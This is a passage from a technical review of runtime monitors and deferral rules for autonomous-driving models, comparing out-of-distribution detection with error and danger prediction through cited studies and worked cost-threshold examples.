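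The three targets also need different test data. Testing a detector of unfamiliar scenes requires only knowing which dataset each image came from. Testing for errors requires the right answer for every image and the output of a particular model. Testing for danger requires knowing what happened next, which usually means using a simulator. Each test takes more work than the one before, which is probably why so many studies test only for unfamiliarity.

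### The case for testing against errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that testers should judge a monitor, the component that rejects unsafe outputs, by the errors it catches. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the right one, the model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. The set, called the scope, is specific to one network and changes when that network is retrained. By the usual definition, whether a scene is unfamiliar depends only on the task and the training data.

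Their first objection to detecting unfamiliarity is that nobody can say where it begins. One of their networks was right on 93.7% of a set of small photographs. Brightening the photographs by a factor of two lowered this to 80.4%, and factors of three and four lowered it to 55.2% and 37.9%. If we call the first brightened set unfamiliar, a perfect detector flags all of it and so rejects about four right answers for every wrong one.

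The second objection is that models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong, which would remain true even if everyone agreed on a boundary. To measure the effect, Guérin and colleagues used the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, and counted the errors it would catch. They did this for two networks and 27 unfamiliar datasets, which contained new kinds of object, distorted images or adversarial attacks (small changes computed to mislead a network). With new kinds of object, where every answer is wrong by definition, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases. It did worse on distorted and attacked images, where it also rejected many right answers.

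The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, and it would probably be much higher on a road. Suppose a classifier is right on 94% of familiar images and wrong on all unfamiliar ones. With equal numbers of both, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 100 of every 106 errors. If only 1% of images are unfamiliar, it catches about 14% of the errors, because most errors are then on familiar images. In the earlier example of 1,000 driving frames, flagging the whole far band would catch 52 of the 142 errors and reject 48 correct answers.

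Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the target is errors or unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input only if its features lie within boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images.

They also found an easy improvement, which is to leave misclassified training images out when fitting the monitor. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 treats those errors as normal. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors that a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision (the share of rejections that were justified).

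Later work develops this argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based aircraft landing, broadens the definition so that the monitor accepts inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. Planners need this broader definition because a planned path never matches the recorded one exactly.

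Guérin and colleagues say testers should measure the real goal directly when that is easy. This argument is convincing for tests on labelled data, but direct measurement is hard in a country where nobody has labelled any images yet, so a familiarity score may be all that is available there. By the same reasoning, though they don't take it this far, a driving test should measure danger wherever a simulator makes that possible, because an error is itself only a stand-in for danger.

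None of their experiments used street scenes.

### Recognising unfamiliar street images

Detectors can be very good at the narrower task. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, took features from four foundation models and measured how densely the Cityscapes training images fill the space around each new image. Their best results came from Grounding DINO, a model trained to find objects from text descriptions, combined with a normalising flow. A flow is a network that learns a reversible transformation g, which turns the training features into a standard bell-shaped distribution. The density at a new feature vector f then follows from

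log p(f) = log N(g(f); 0, I) + log |det J(f)|

where N is the bell-shaped density and the last term corrects for how much g stretches the space near f.

The table gives the AUROC for separating ordinary Cityscapes images from four sets of unfamiliar ones. The three methods listed below the flow use the outputs, features or gradients of a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes.

| Score | Real obstacles on the road | Objects added by image editing | Artificial fog | Artificial rain |
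|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow on Grounding DINO | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Size of gradients | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Entropy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The comparison changes both the features and the formula, but other results in the paper suggest that each matters. With features from a similar network trained only on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the flow's AUROC for the added objects fell to 0.91. With Grounding DINO's features and a simpler formula, the average similarity to all training images, AUROC fell to 0.60. The same kind of averaging made the empty gap between two clusters look familiar. However, the simpler formula reached 0.93 with features from CLIP, another foundation model, so it is not always a bad choice.

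Artificial weather was also easier to detect than real weather. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the flow missed at most 2% of images with artificial rain but 35% of images with real rain. It missed thin artificial fog about as often as real rain (36%).

Nearest neighbours did poorly here, but in an April 2026 benchmark of nine detectors, those that measure distance in feature space gave the best and steadiest results. Density-based detectors came close. The benchmark used simulated and real driving images, altered by three kinds of weather and four kinds of adversarial attack. Results varied more from one alteration to another for detectors that reconstruct the image or rely on generative adversarial networks. Differences in the features probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Both studies tested how well detectors identify unfamiliarity,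 so neither ranking shows which detector finds the most errors.

Keser and colleagues did one test of whether the flow's familiarity scores relate to segmentation errors. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, ran them on street images from India, and measured accuracy on the images that the flow scored as most familiar. For one network, intersection over union was 43.6% on all images, 46.9% on the most familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. A vehicle using this filter would have to discard three quarters of its images to gain only 5.8 points. This task is harder than telling two datasets apart, because every Indian image is somewhat unfamiliar. Keser and colleagues did not try filtering by the network's own confidence, so it is unclear whether the flow adds anything to it.

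### Damaged images

Blur, noise and compression make an image unusual without adding anything new to the scene. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on network to place images with the same damage close together, whatever the images show. They scored each image by its distance from the average position of clean images.

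On everyday photographs with the heaviest damage, this score reached an AUROC of 0.97. With the object detector's ordinary features, nearest neighbours reached 0.79, Mahalanobis distance 0.75 and the best flow 0.74. The flow did best on street scenes but worst of these four methods here. A likely reason is that Cityscapes images resemble one another, so fog or a strange object stands out, while everyday photographs differ so much in content that blur hardly shows in the density. Becker and colleagues also had to compress the features heavily before fitting the flow.

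By design, their score does not respond to new content, so a sharp picture of an unfamiliar roundabout should pass as normal. They say that it is not a calibrated predictor of failure. It does cover a case where an object detector's confidence is no help. When fog or dirt hides everything, the detector may find no objects, so there is no prediction to be unsure about and the result looks the same as an empty road. In real dense fog the AUROC was lower, at 0.77, and it rose to 0.82 after training with artificial weather.

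### Rejecting pixels by distance

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) used a distance score to find errors directly. For three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, they rejected pixels based on their Mahalanobis distance from the predicted class. They computed this distance from the networks' 19 class outputs rather than from deeper features. They fitted it only to correctly labelled training pixels, which agrees with Guérin and colleagues' advice.

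They defined risk as one minus intersection over union and required a risk of at most 15% with at least half the pixels still covered. The table shows the results for DeepLab with its larger backbone, the network that held up best on new datasets. It also shows the coverage left for a second network, PSPNet.

| Test images | IoU, all pixels (DeepLab) | AUROC for errors (DeepLab) | Coverage at 15% risk (DeepLab) | Coverage at 15% risk (PSPNet) |
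|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 81.0% | 0.88 | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| KITTI-360, validation (Karlsruhe) | 74.7% | 0.79 | 93.5% | 86.2% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 68.8% | 0.69 | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 57.5% | 0.73 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 57.3% | 0.69 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

On images from near the training region, rejecting one or two pixels in a hundred was enough to meet the required risk. On the American images, almost no pixels could be kept at that risk, and keeping half of them meant accepting a risk of 28.6% even with the best network. The networks made more errors on these images, and the distance was also worse at identifying those errors. With PSPNet, a stricter threshold sometimes increased the risk because it removed a larger share of the correct pixels than of the wrong ones.

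These figures are a best case in one respect, because Henriksson and colleagues set the range of thresholds separately for each image, from its own smallest and largest distances, which they say is infeasible in a moving car. But the figures may also overstate the errors. The datasets differ in cameras and labelling rules, and A2D2 splits some classes that Cityscapes treats as one, so some of the "errors" may be disagreements between annotators.

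High pixel coverage can also hide a serious loss. A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, so the 1.3% that DeepLab lost on the validation set could contain more than 25 distant pedestrians of 20 by 50 pixels each.

Henriksson and colleagues call a whole dataset out-of-distribution when no threshold meets both requirements. This defines unfamiliarity by a network's errors, so the label depends on the network. The KITTI-360 validation images count as in-distribution for two of the networks and out-of-distribution for the third, which had only 46% coverage at the required risk.

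### Doubt about where other cars will go

A study of trajectory prediction shows the difference between unfamiliar and wrong within a single set of models. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity in Motion*, split the uncertainty of small ensembles into aleatoric and epistemic parts, using the same difference of entropies as for classifiers. To get an entropy for trajectories, the team fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the end points that each of three networks predicted. They then drew N sample points y_n from the mixtures and estimated the entropy as

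H ≈ −(1/N) Σ_n log p(y_n)

On nuScenes, a set of real urban drives, the uncertainty of an ensemble of three different networks correlated only modestly with prediction error, measured on the best of five proposed trajectories. The correlation was 0.38 for total uncertainty, 0.36 for the aleatoric part and 0.28 for the epistemic part. Even total uncertainty accounts for only about 14% of the variation in error.

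They then altered the scenes by reversing or shuffling a car's past track, blanking half of every track or deleting three quarters of the lanes. This time the epistemic part was the clearest signal. For every alteration except the blanked tracks, its median was higher than its upper quartile in the original scenes.

Both results make sense. At a familiar T-junction, a car may turn left or right, and its past track doesn't determine which. A predictor can be badly wrong there even with enough training data, so a score meant to predict errors should include aleatoric uncertainty. That uncertainty should be left out of a score meant to detect unfamiliar scenes, or the score will flag familiar T-junctions too.

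The correlation between total uncertainty and error fell in most of the altered scenes. The alterations imitate faulty sensors and maps, so the study does not show what would happen on a new road layout.

Distelzweig and colleagues also tested the variance measure that Filos and colleagues used for planning. It correlated only weakly with error on the original scenes, between 0.04 and 0.17. But Filos and colleagues designed the measure to rate a vehicle's own plan, and Distelzweig and colleagues applied it to forecasts of other cars.

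### Learning and tracking the error itself

A developer who wants to predict a model's errors can also train a network to do so. Shao, Li and Wang (2023), in *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, first train a trajectory predictor and freeze it. They then train a second, smaller network to estimate the error in metres at each point of the predicted path, using the path and the predictor's internal features as inputs. Unlike an ensemble, this method needs only one pass through the predictor.

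They judge the estimates with what is in effect a risk-coverage curve, where the risk is the average error in metres. Their score compares the area under this curve with the areas that result from removing predictions at random and in perfect order:

score = (random − model) / (random − perfect)

If the areas are 1.0 for random removal, 0.4 for perfect removal and 0.6 for the model, the score is 0.67. The weakness of the approach is that the second network learns only from errors in its training data. If that data included no roundabouts, the network's estimate at a roundabout is as much an extrapolation as the prediction it is checking. Shao and colleagues trained on recordings from one intersection and used a second intersection, in Bulgaria, as an extra test.

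Guo and colleagues, whose barely visible changes to a neighbouring car's track came up earlier, wait for the real errors and look for a lasting change in them. Their method, CUSUM, keeps a running total W. At each step it adds the logarithm of how much more likely the latest error ε is under the distribution for unfamiliar scenes, g, than under the one for familiar scenes, f:

W_t = max(W_{t−1} + log[g(ε_t)/f(ε_t)], 0)

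An alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold b. Suppose errors average 2 m in familiar scenes and 4 m in unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 2 m in both. Each error ε then adds (ε − 3)/2 to W. A 4 m error adds 0.5 and a 2 m error subtracts 0.5, so with b = 7 the alarm sounds after 14 consecutive errors of 4 m. If a single large error occurs among many small ones, the small errors that follow soon cancel its effect on W. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

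On one dataset of urban traffic, CUSUM needed 3 samples to detect a change, while two standard tests needed 15 and 50. All methods were set to the same average time between false alarms. The 3-sample result assumes that the developer knows both error distributions in full. With only their means and variances, the delay was 8 samples.

These figures leave out a further delay, because the error of a forecast is known only once the other car has moved. Each forecast on this dataset covers six time steps, so the full error arrives six steps late, although a vehicle could check the first predicted position after one step. Guo and colleagues also built their unfamiliar scenes with a method meant to worsen the predictions, which more than doubled the average error on this dataset. Because the unfamiliar scenes are also the ones the model predicts badly, the test can't show how the method would treat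 an unfamiliar scene that the model predicts well.

### Early warning before a simulated car leaves the road

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) provides the clearest test of whether detectors predict danger. A small network trained in sunny weather steers a car around a track in the Udacity simulator at about 48 km/h, and the car fails if it leaves the track. The test set has 265 failures from three sources: extreme weather and darkness, milder weather, and sunny drives with deliberately faulty steering networks.

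The doubt score is the variance of the steering angles predicted by an ensemble or by repeated passes with dropout. Grewal and colleagues fitted a distribution to the scores from a normal sunny drive and set the alarm threshold far into its upper tail. They checked whether the highest score in a one-second window crossed the threshold one, two or three seconds before each failure. They compared this method with two older detectors. SelfOracle measures how badly a second network reconstructs the camera image, and ThirdEye uses maps of the image areas that influence the steering.

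Each cell gives the share of failures caught, followed by the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over the three sources.

| Score | 1 s before | 2 s before | 3 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 84% / 89% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 81% | 97% / 81% | 84% / 71% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% / 39% | 95% / 38% | 83% / 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% / 67% | 79% / 60% | 64% / 53% |
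| ThirdEye | 93% / 25% | 89% / 25% | 82% / 24% |

At this speed, the car travels about 40 m in three seconds, and Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator that found three seconds enough to prevent a failure. According to the paper's abstract, ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms, even with few networks. That holds for 50 networks up to two seconds ahead, but with five networks, 58% of the alarms in extreme weather were false. The five-network ensemble still gets 87 out of 100 in extreme weather on the paper's main score, because the score gives much more weight to missed failures than to false alarms.

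The results in bad weather don't prove that the score predicts danger. According to the method section, false alarms were counted in normal sunny drives. If so, a detector that only recognised snow could catch every failure in snow and never raise a false alarm. This is difficult to reconcile with the results section, which describes precision as measured in abnormal conditions, a test that would be harder.

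The faulty networks give better evidence, because they failed in the same sunshine as the training drives. Three seconds ahead, SelfOracle caught only 41% of these failures, while the ensemble of five caught 81% with no false alarms. Familiar weather and scenery evidently made the images easy to reconstruct even as the car was heading off the track. However, the recorded drives came from earlier work, and Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for their ensembles, so the networks that produced the doubt scores were apparently not the ones that left the road. The new networks' disagreement may have reflected an unusual camera angle as the car drifted.

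The ensembles were fast, at 2.5 ms per image for five networks and 17.7 ms for 50, but each network was only about 4.7 MB and the images were tiny. A modern planner is far larger. The track also had no junctions to misread, and the only danger recorded was leaving it. In other experiments, the car can slow down or stop when its score rises, which is a different test from giving a warning.

### Which score suits which target

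The evidence most strongly supports detecting unfamiliar scenes by density or distance in a good feature space, and the features matter at least as much as the formula. Damaged images are an exception, because a distance trained to detect them did much better than general ones.

No family of scores is clearly best at finding errors. The Mahalanobis distance worked well on Cityscapes and poorly on American roads. Total uncertainty was usually the best signal for trajectories, but it was weak. Learning the error directly fits the target best, but it depends on having examples of the right kind of failure. Ensembles were best at detecting danger in the one simulator study here, on a task far simpler than city driving.

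Some of the disagreement between studies arises because they measure different things. Keser and colleagues present their monitor as promising for safety because it tells datasets apart almost perfectly. Henriksson and colleagues could not make segmentation safe enough on American roads at any useful coverage. Both results could hold for the same images, because a detector might recognise every American street as unfamiliar and still not help decide which pixels to trust. Similarly, SelfOracle appears to work well when bad weather causes the failures but poorly when the steering network causes them.

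None of these studies recorded the distance score, the model's errors and the outcome of the drive for the same scenes, which a direct comparison would require. With those records, developers could count how many unfamiliar scenes the model handles correctly and how many of its errors put the car at risk.

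## When to defer: thresholds, costs and changing conditions

A vehicle can act on any of these scores once its developers set a threshold, and the best threshold depends on what errors and deferrals cost. Suppose the model is wrong in scene x with probability r(x) and the fallback is wrong there with probability f(x). An error costs C and a deferral costs c. Acting on the model's output then has an expected cost of r(x)·C. Deferring has an expected cost of c + f(x)·C, provided that the fallback's errors do as much harm as the model's. The vehicle should therefore defer when

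r(x)·C > c + f(x)·C

or, after dividing by C, when r(x) > c/C + f(x).

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 studied classifiers that can reject an input and in 1970 analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. In the simplest version, the fallback is never wrong, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, so the classifier rejects an input when its highest class probability is at most 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier acts only when that probability is above 0.8. It acts the same way at 0.88 as at 0.96, so the probability needs to be accurate only near the threshold. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for a cost c(x) that varies with the input, which suits driving because the cost of stopping is higher on a motorway than on an empty side street.

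C is an average over all errors, and most errors are harmless. If one labelling error in 10,000 leads to a collision, and a collision is as bad as 50,000 deferrals, then an error is on average only five times as bad as a deferral.

### Confidence and distance as estimates of the chance of error

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with the exact class probabilities, which are never available in practice. The true r(x) for a new scene is therefore unknown, and it is usually estimated as one minus the model's confidence. With this estimate and a fallback that makes no errors, a confidence threshold of 0.9 is right if an error is ten times as bad as a deferral.

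In the example of 1,000 frames, this estimate fails far from the training data. For the 80 confident far frames, it gives an error rate of 5% instead of 50%. Distance provides a second estimate, the error rate that testers measured in the frame's distance band. They can also combine the two and use the error rate among frames with similar distance and similar confidence:

| Group | Frames | Error rate | Deferring pays if an error costs more than |
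|---|---|---|---|
| Near, confidence ≥ 0.9 | 600 | 2% | 50 deferrals |
| Middle, confidence ≥ 0.9 | 120 | 10% | 10 deferrals |
| Near, confidence < 0.9 | 100 | 30% | 3.3 deferrals |
| Middle, confidence < 0.9 | 80 | 45% | 2.2 deferrals |
| Far, confidence ≥ 0.9 | 80 | 50% | 2 deferrals |
| Far, confidence < 0.9 | 20 | 60% | 1.7 deferrals |

The last column is one divided by the error rate and assumes a faultless fallback.

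If the model defers on far frames as well as low-confidence ones, it makes 24 errors on the 720 frames it still handles, instead of 64 on 800. Of the 80 extra deferrals, 40 prevent an error and 40 are needless, so the change is worthwhile if an error is more than twice as bad as a deferral.

At a cost ratio of five, never deferring costs 142 × 5 = 710 units, where one unit is the cost of a deferral. Deferring only on far frames costs 550 units, deferring only on low confidence costs 520, and deferring on both costs 400. Distance alone does worse than confidence alone here because most errors fall outside the far band.

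The break-even point is only as precise as the measured error rate. For the 80 confident far frames, the break-even ratio is between 1.6 and 2.6 if the frames are independent, and between 1.3 and 4.8 if they come from only four visits to roundabouts. Above a ratio of 50, the rule defers on every frame, so the car never drives itself. This will happen if a developer sets C to the full cost of a collision without allowing for how few errors lead to one.

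### When the fallback makes mistakes

If the fallback is wrong on a quarter of the 80 confident far frames, deferring on them prevents 40 errors but causes 20. Deferring is then worthwhile only if an error is more than four times as bad as a deferral. If the fallback is wrong on half of them, deferring is never worthwhile, because it causes as many errors as it prevents.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that deferring a set of cases raises overall accuracy only if the fallback is more accurate than the model on that set. On the confident near frames, the fallback would have to be right more than 98% of the time.

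One test of deferral used a model that predicts, from weather and river data, whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The model's own predictions were right on 92.7% of all days and on 93.05% of the days it deferred. When a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time handled the deferred days, overall accuracy fell to 91.3%. With a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, it rose to 93.6%.

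The rule also weights some errors more heavily than others. In the main scenario, a missed warm day counts as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. With a perfect reviewer, the system should defer a "safe" prediction if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a "too warm" prediction only if that chance exceeds 33%. A driving model needs a similar distinction, because labelling a pedestrian as road is far more dangerous than labelling road as a pedestrian.

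The fallback's error rate can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They trained a system that uses the expert's recent record when deciding whether to defer, and it beat standard methods in tests with simulated experts. However, the system can observe the expert's accuracy only on the cases it hands over.

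### Rare scenes and false alarms

Unfamiliar scenes are rare on most roads, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Let π be the share of unfamiliar frames, d the share of them that the detector flags and a the share of familiar frames it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)a]

Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones. In a million frames, it flags 950 unfamiliar and 49,950 familiar frames, so only 1.9% of its alarms are real. At ten frames per second, it raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. For half of its alarms to be real, it could flag only about 0.1% of familiar frames, which would still produce about 34 false alarms an hour.

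Under the cost rule, such an alarm is of little use. Suppose the model is wrong on half of the unfamiliar frames and 6% of the familiar ones, and the detector's false alarms are independent of the model's errors. An alarm then raises the chance of an error only from 6.0% to 6.8%, so it should change the decision only if the cost ratio falls in a narrow range.

Unfamiliar scenes are much more common in benchmarks than on ordinary roads, which partly hides this problem. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, compares detectors by AUROC, false-alarm rate at 95% detection, and delay. For eight of nine kinds of anomaly, the same detector scored best on both AUROC and false-alarm rate, but a false-alarm rate lower than other detectors' may still be far too high for a car.

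Counting frames also exaggerates the number of interruptions, since one odd-looking lorry can trigger dozens of alarms in a row. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a run of consecutive alarms as one event. Its monitor, RiskMonitor, is a small network that uses a planner's internal outputs to predict whether the planned path will come within one metre of another road user. The paper tests it with four planners on recorded drives from nuScenes. The better of two versions caught between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds.

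Dangerous episodes were frequent in this test, with the planners producing a new one every 26 to 45 seconds. Xiong, Liu and colleagues add that 50 minutes of test driving is too short to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour, which is closer to what a real car would need.

### Waiting for more evidence

A vehicle can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious frames in a row. If false alarms were independent at 5% per frame, requiring three would cut them from 1,800 an hour to four or five. The first three frames of an unfamiliar stretch would still trigger the alarm 86% of the time. The wait would be 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 3 m.

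However, false alarms are not independent. A strange billboard that stays in view for three seconds can trigger 30 in a row, and this rule would not filter them out. The rule works well only against brief fluctuations in the score.

In CUSUM, the running total of evidence that Guo and colleagues apply to trajectory errors, raising the alarm threshold b makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. If errors in familiar scenes are independent and follow the assumed distribution, the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^b samples, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to b. In the earlier example, b = 7 gave a delay of 14 samples. The guaranteed mean time to a false alarm is then e⁷, or about 1,100 samples, which is under two minutes at ten samples per second. Guaranteeing a mean of an hour requires b = 10.5. The delay is then 21 samples, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about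 29 m.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports an early test in simulated drives behind another car, with very few false alarms and a detection delay of less than 20 frames, or one second. The detector's settings were chosen to keep the average delay below 25 frames, so the delay was partly a design choice.

A fixed threshold also works poorly when ordinary traffic changes. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a trip from a busy city centre to an airport. Prediction errors are large among pedestrians and cyclists and small on the motorway, so a threshold that suits one part of the trip is wrong for the other. In their data, errors fell into a low group and a high group. The high group made up 6% to 42% of the total, depending on the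 predictor and dataset. The number of road users and their speeds hardly changed when errors moved from one group to the other, so neither could be used as a warning.

The detector uses the latest error to assign the traffic to a group, and adapts its threshold to how much errors in that group have varied recently. On three datasets, it detected changes faster and with fewer false alarms than detectors with a fixed threshold. But errors at an unfamiliar roundabout could look like those in ordinary heavy traffic, and the detector would then apply the heavy-traffic threshold.

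### Learned deferral compared with uncertainty thresholds

Developers can also train a network to learn when to defer. In learned deferral, a classifier has an extra output that means "defer", and training raises this output on examples that a human expert gets right. As Mou and colleagues explain, the ideal network defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. This is the cost rule with c = 0, and other versions add a cost for deferring. Because the network learns when to defer from its training data, what it learns may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

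*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compares two learned deferral methods with five that defer when an uncertainty score crosses a threshold. It tests them on about 100,000 photographs of the retina, 3% of which show glaucoma. If a method defers the right images, its accuracy on the rest should rise as it defers more.

On familiar images, one learned method began to get worse when it deferred about 15% of the images, and the other at about 40%. Small changes in the assumed cost of deferral caused large changes in how many images the two methods deferred. One of them had learned a shortcut of deferring images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it classified them correctly.

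Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the images or added noise. The learned deferral methods became less predictable, and on noisy images one of them consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly. The best uncertainty method was SWAG, which records how a network's weights vary during training and samples several networks from that range. On noisy images, only SWAG and one other uncertainty method still worked as intended. Monte Carlo dropout did worst, even on familiar images, although it had beaten SNGP at ranking street scenes in changing light. So the choice of uncertainty method mattered at least as much as whether deferral was learned or set by a threshold.

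Wundram and Baumgartner also tried photographs from a camera that was not in the training data. No model classified these acceptably, so they considered testing deferral on them meaningless. But deferral matters most for such images, and a rule that deferred nearly all of them would have worked as intended.

The weakness may not apply to all learned methods. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) reports that a different training method performed well across various datasets and corruptions.

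### A fixed threshold in new buildings

*CLOSER* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of indoor robots, found the opposite ranking. A simulated robot searched for an object such as a bed. When a detector reported a candidate, a second network confirmed it, rejected it or deferred the decision while the robot moved closer. One version of this network had only "yes" and "no" outputs and deferred when its confidence was below a threshold, which the team chose once using familiar buildings. The other had a third output, "uncertain", that it learned from examples.

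Each cell gives the result for the fixed threshold, followed by the result for the trained "uncertain" output.

| Test images | Poor views correctly deferred | Wrong objects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, new buildings | 81.4% / 84.6% | 12.6% / 7.5% |
| Different dataset | 63.7% / 82.1% | 17.9% / 8.6% |
| Difficult artificial images | 46.8% / 79.2% | 23.4% / 9.8% |

The threshold produced almost 50% fewer correct deferrals on the new images because the network still assigned high confidence to poor views. The robot cannot set a better threshold without labels from the new buildings.

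The test favours the trained output, however, because Wu and colleagues used the same rule to label views "uncertain" and to decide which deferrals were correct. The rule covered candidates that were too small, too far away or partly hidden, so the network had to recognise poor views rather than unfamiliar objects. Poor views look much the same in any building, whereas the signs of a likely mistake on a retina photograph may change with the camera. That could explain why learning to defer carried over here but not in the medical study. A driving model could likewise learn to slow down for a blocked view, but this would not help it at an unfamiliar roundabout in full view.

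### Adding a distance gate

Another way to protect a deferral rule is to override it far from the training data. Yu and colleagues train a small model to estimate the chance of an error from six kinds of signal, including confidence, ensemble disagreement and Mahalanobis distance. If the distance exceeds the 95th percentile of the training data, a gate raises the estimate to at least one half. With a perfect reviewer, the system then defers every distant case in which an error costs more than twice as much as a review. The confident far frames have the same break-even point because the model was wrong on half of them, but the gate's value of one half is an assumption rather than a measured error rate.

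On data from later years on the same river, the extra signals did not improve deferral. The learned estimate ranked errors slightly better than confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but the full system had a higher loss, measured in reviews per day, than deferral by confidence (0.567 against 0.416). The system has to identify risks near 1%, and its training data contained only about 100 errors, too few to estimate such small risks well.

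The team then applied the model, without retraining, to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Deferral by confidence sent only 8% to 36% of days to a reviewer and never had the lowest cost. The gate flagged every day at every station, so every day went to a reviewer, at a cost of exactly one review per day. This had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes and have unlimited time.

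When Yu and colleagues instead set every rule to send a fixed share of days for review, the system did hardly better than deferral by confidence. The gate had detected that the rivers were unfamiliar, but it did not identify the days when predictions for them were most likely to be wrong. A car with such a gate might defer on every street of a new city until its developers collected local data.

Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether a hard cut-off like this works better than gradually lowering the model's confidence as density falls, as Yoon and Kim's method does. The task was to detect fraud in bank-account applications, with noise added to a fifth of the test cases. At the highest noise level, errors cost 4.83 units per 100 cases with the cut-off, 5.48 with lowered confidence and 5.89 with ordinary learned deferral. At the lowest noise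 level, the cut-off and lowered confidence were almost equal, at 5.18 and 5.17.

Lowering the model's confidence did worse in heavy noise because the system still left some unfamiliar cases to the model. With two classes, the model's estimated chance of being right never falls below 50%, however unfamiliar the case. But the experts were simulated and could handle 40% of all cases, twice the number of noisy ones. The result may not hold when there are more unfamiliar cases than the fallback can handle.

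### Guarantees and the data they need

All of these rules depend on past data. A threshold is right only if a given score means the same thing on the road as in the test set, and CUSUM's limit on false alarms holds only while errors in familiar scenes follow the recorded distribution. Conformal prediction offers a formal guarantee with fewer assumptions, but it also needs the test data to resemble the calibration data.

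Suppose a developer records the prediction errors for a neighbouring car in 99 scenes, and the 90th smallest error is 2 m. If the next scene is like these 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is at most 2 m. A planner can then keep 2 m away from the predicted position. This holds however good or bad the predictor is, provided the scenes are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them doesn't change their joint probability.

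Even then, the 90% is an average over all scenes, so the figure for unfamiliar ones can be much lower.

If the new scenes come from a different distribution, the guarantee weakens. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that it falls by at most ρ, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If 5% of scenes are of a new kind and the rest are unchanged, a 90% guarantee becomes 85%. In a district where every scene is new, ρ can be 1, which leaves no guarantee.

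Several methods try to fix this. Robust conformal prediction adds a safety margin for shifts up to a chosen size, but that size must be known in advance. Adaptive conformal prediction widens the margin after a miss and narrows it after a success. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the adaptive method's guarantee holds only on average over time. The method could fail at every roundabout and still reach 90% overall if roundabouts make up less than a tenth of the trip.

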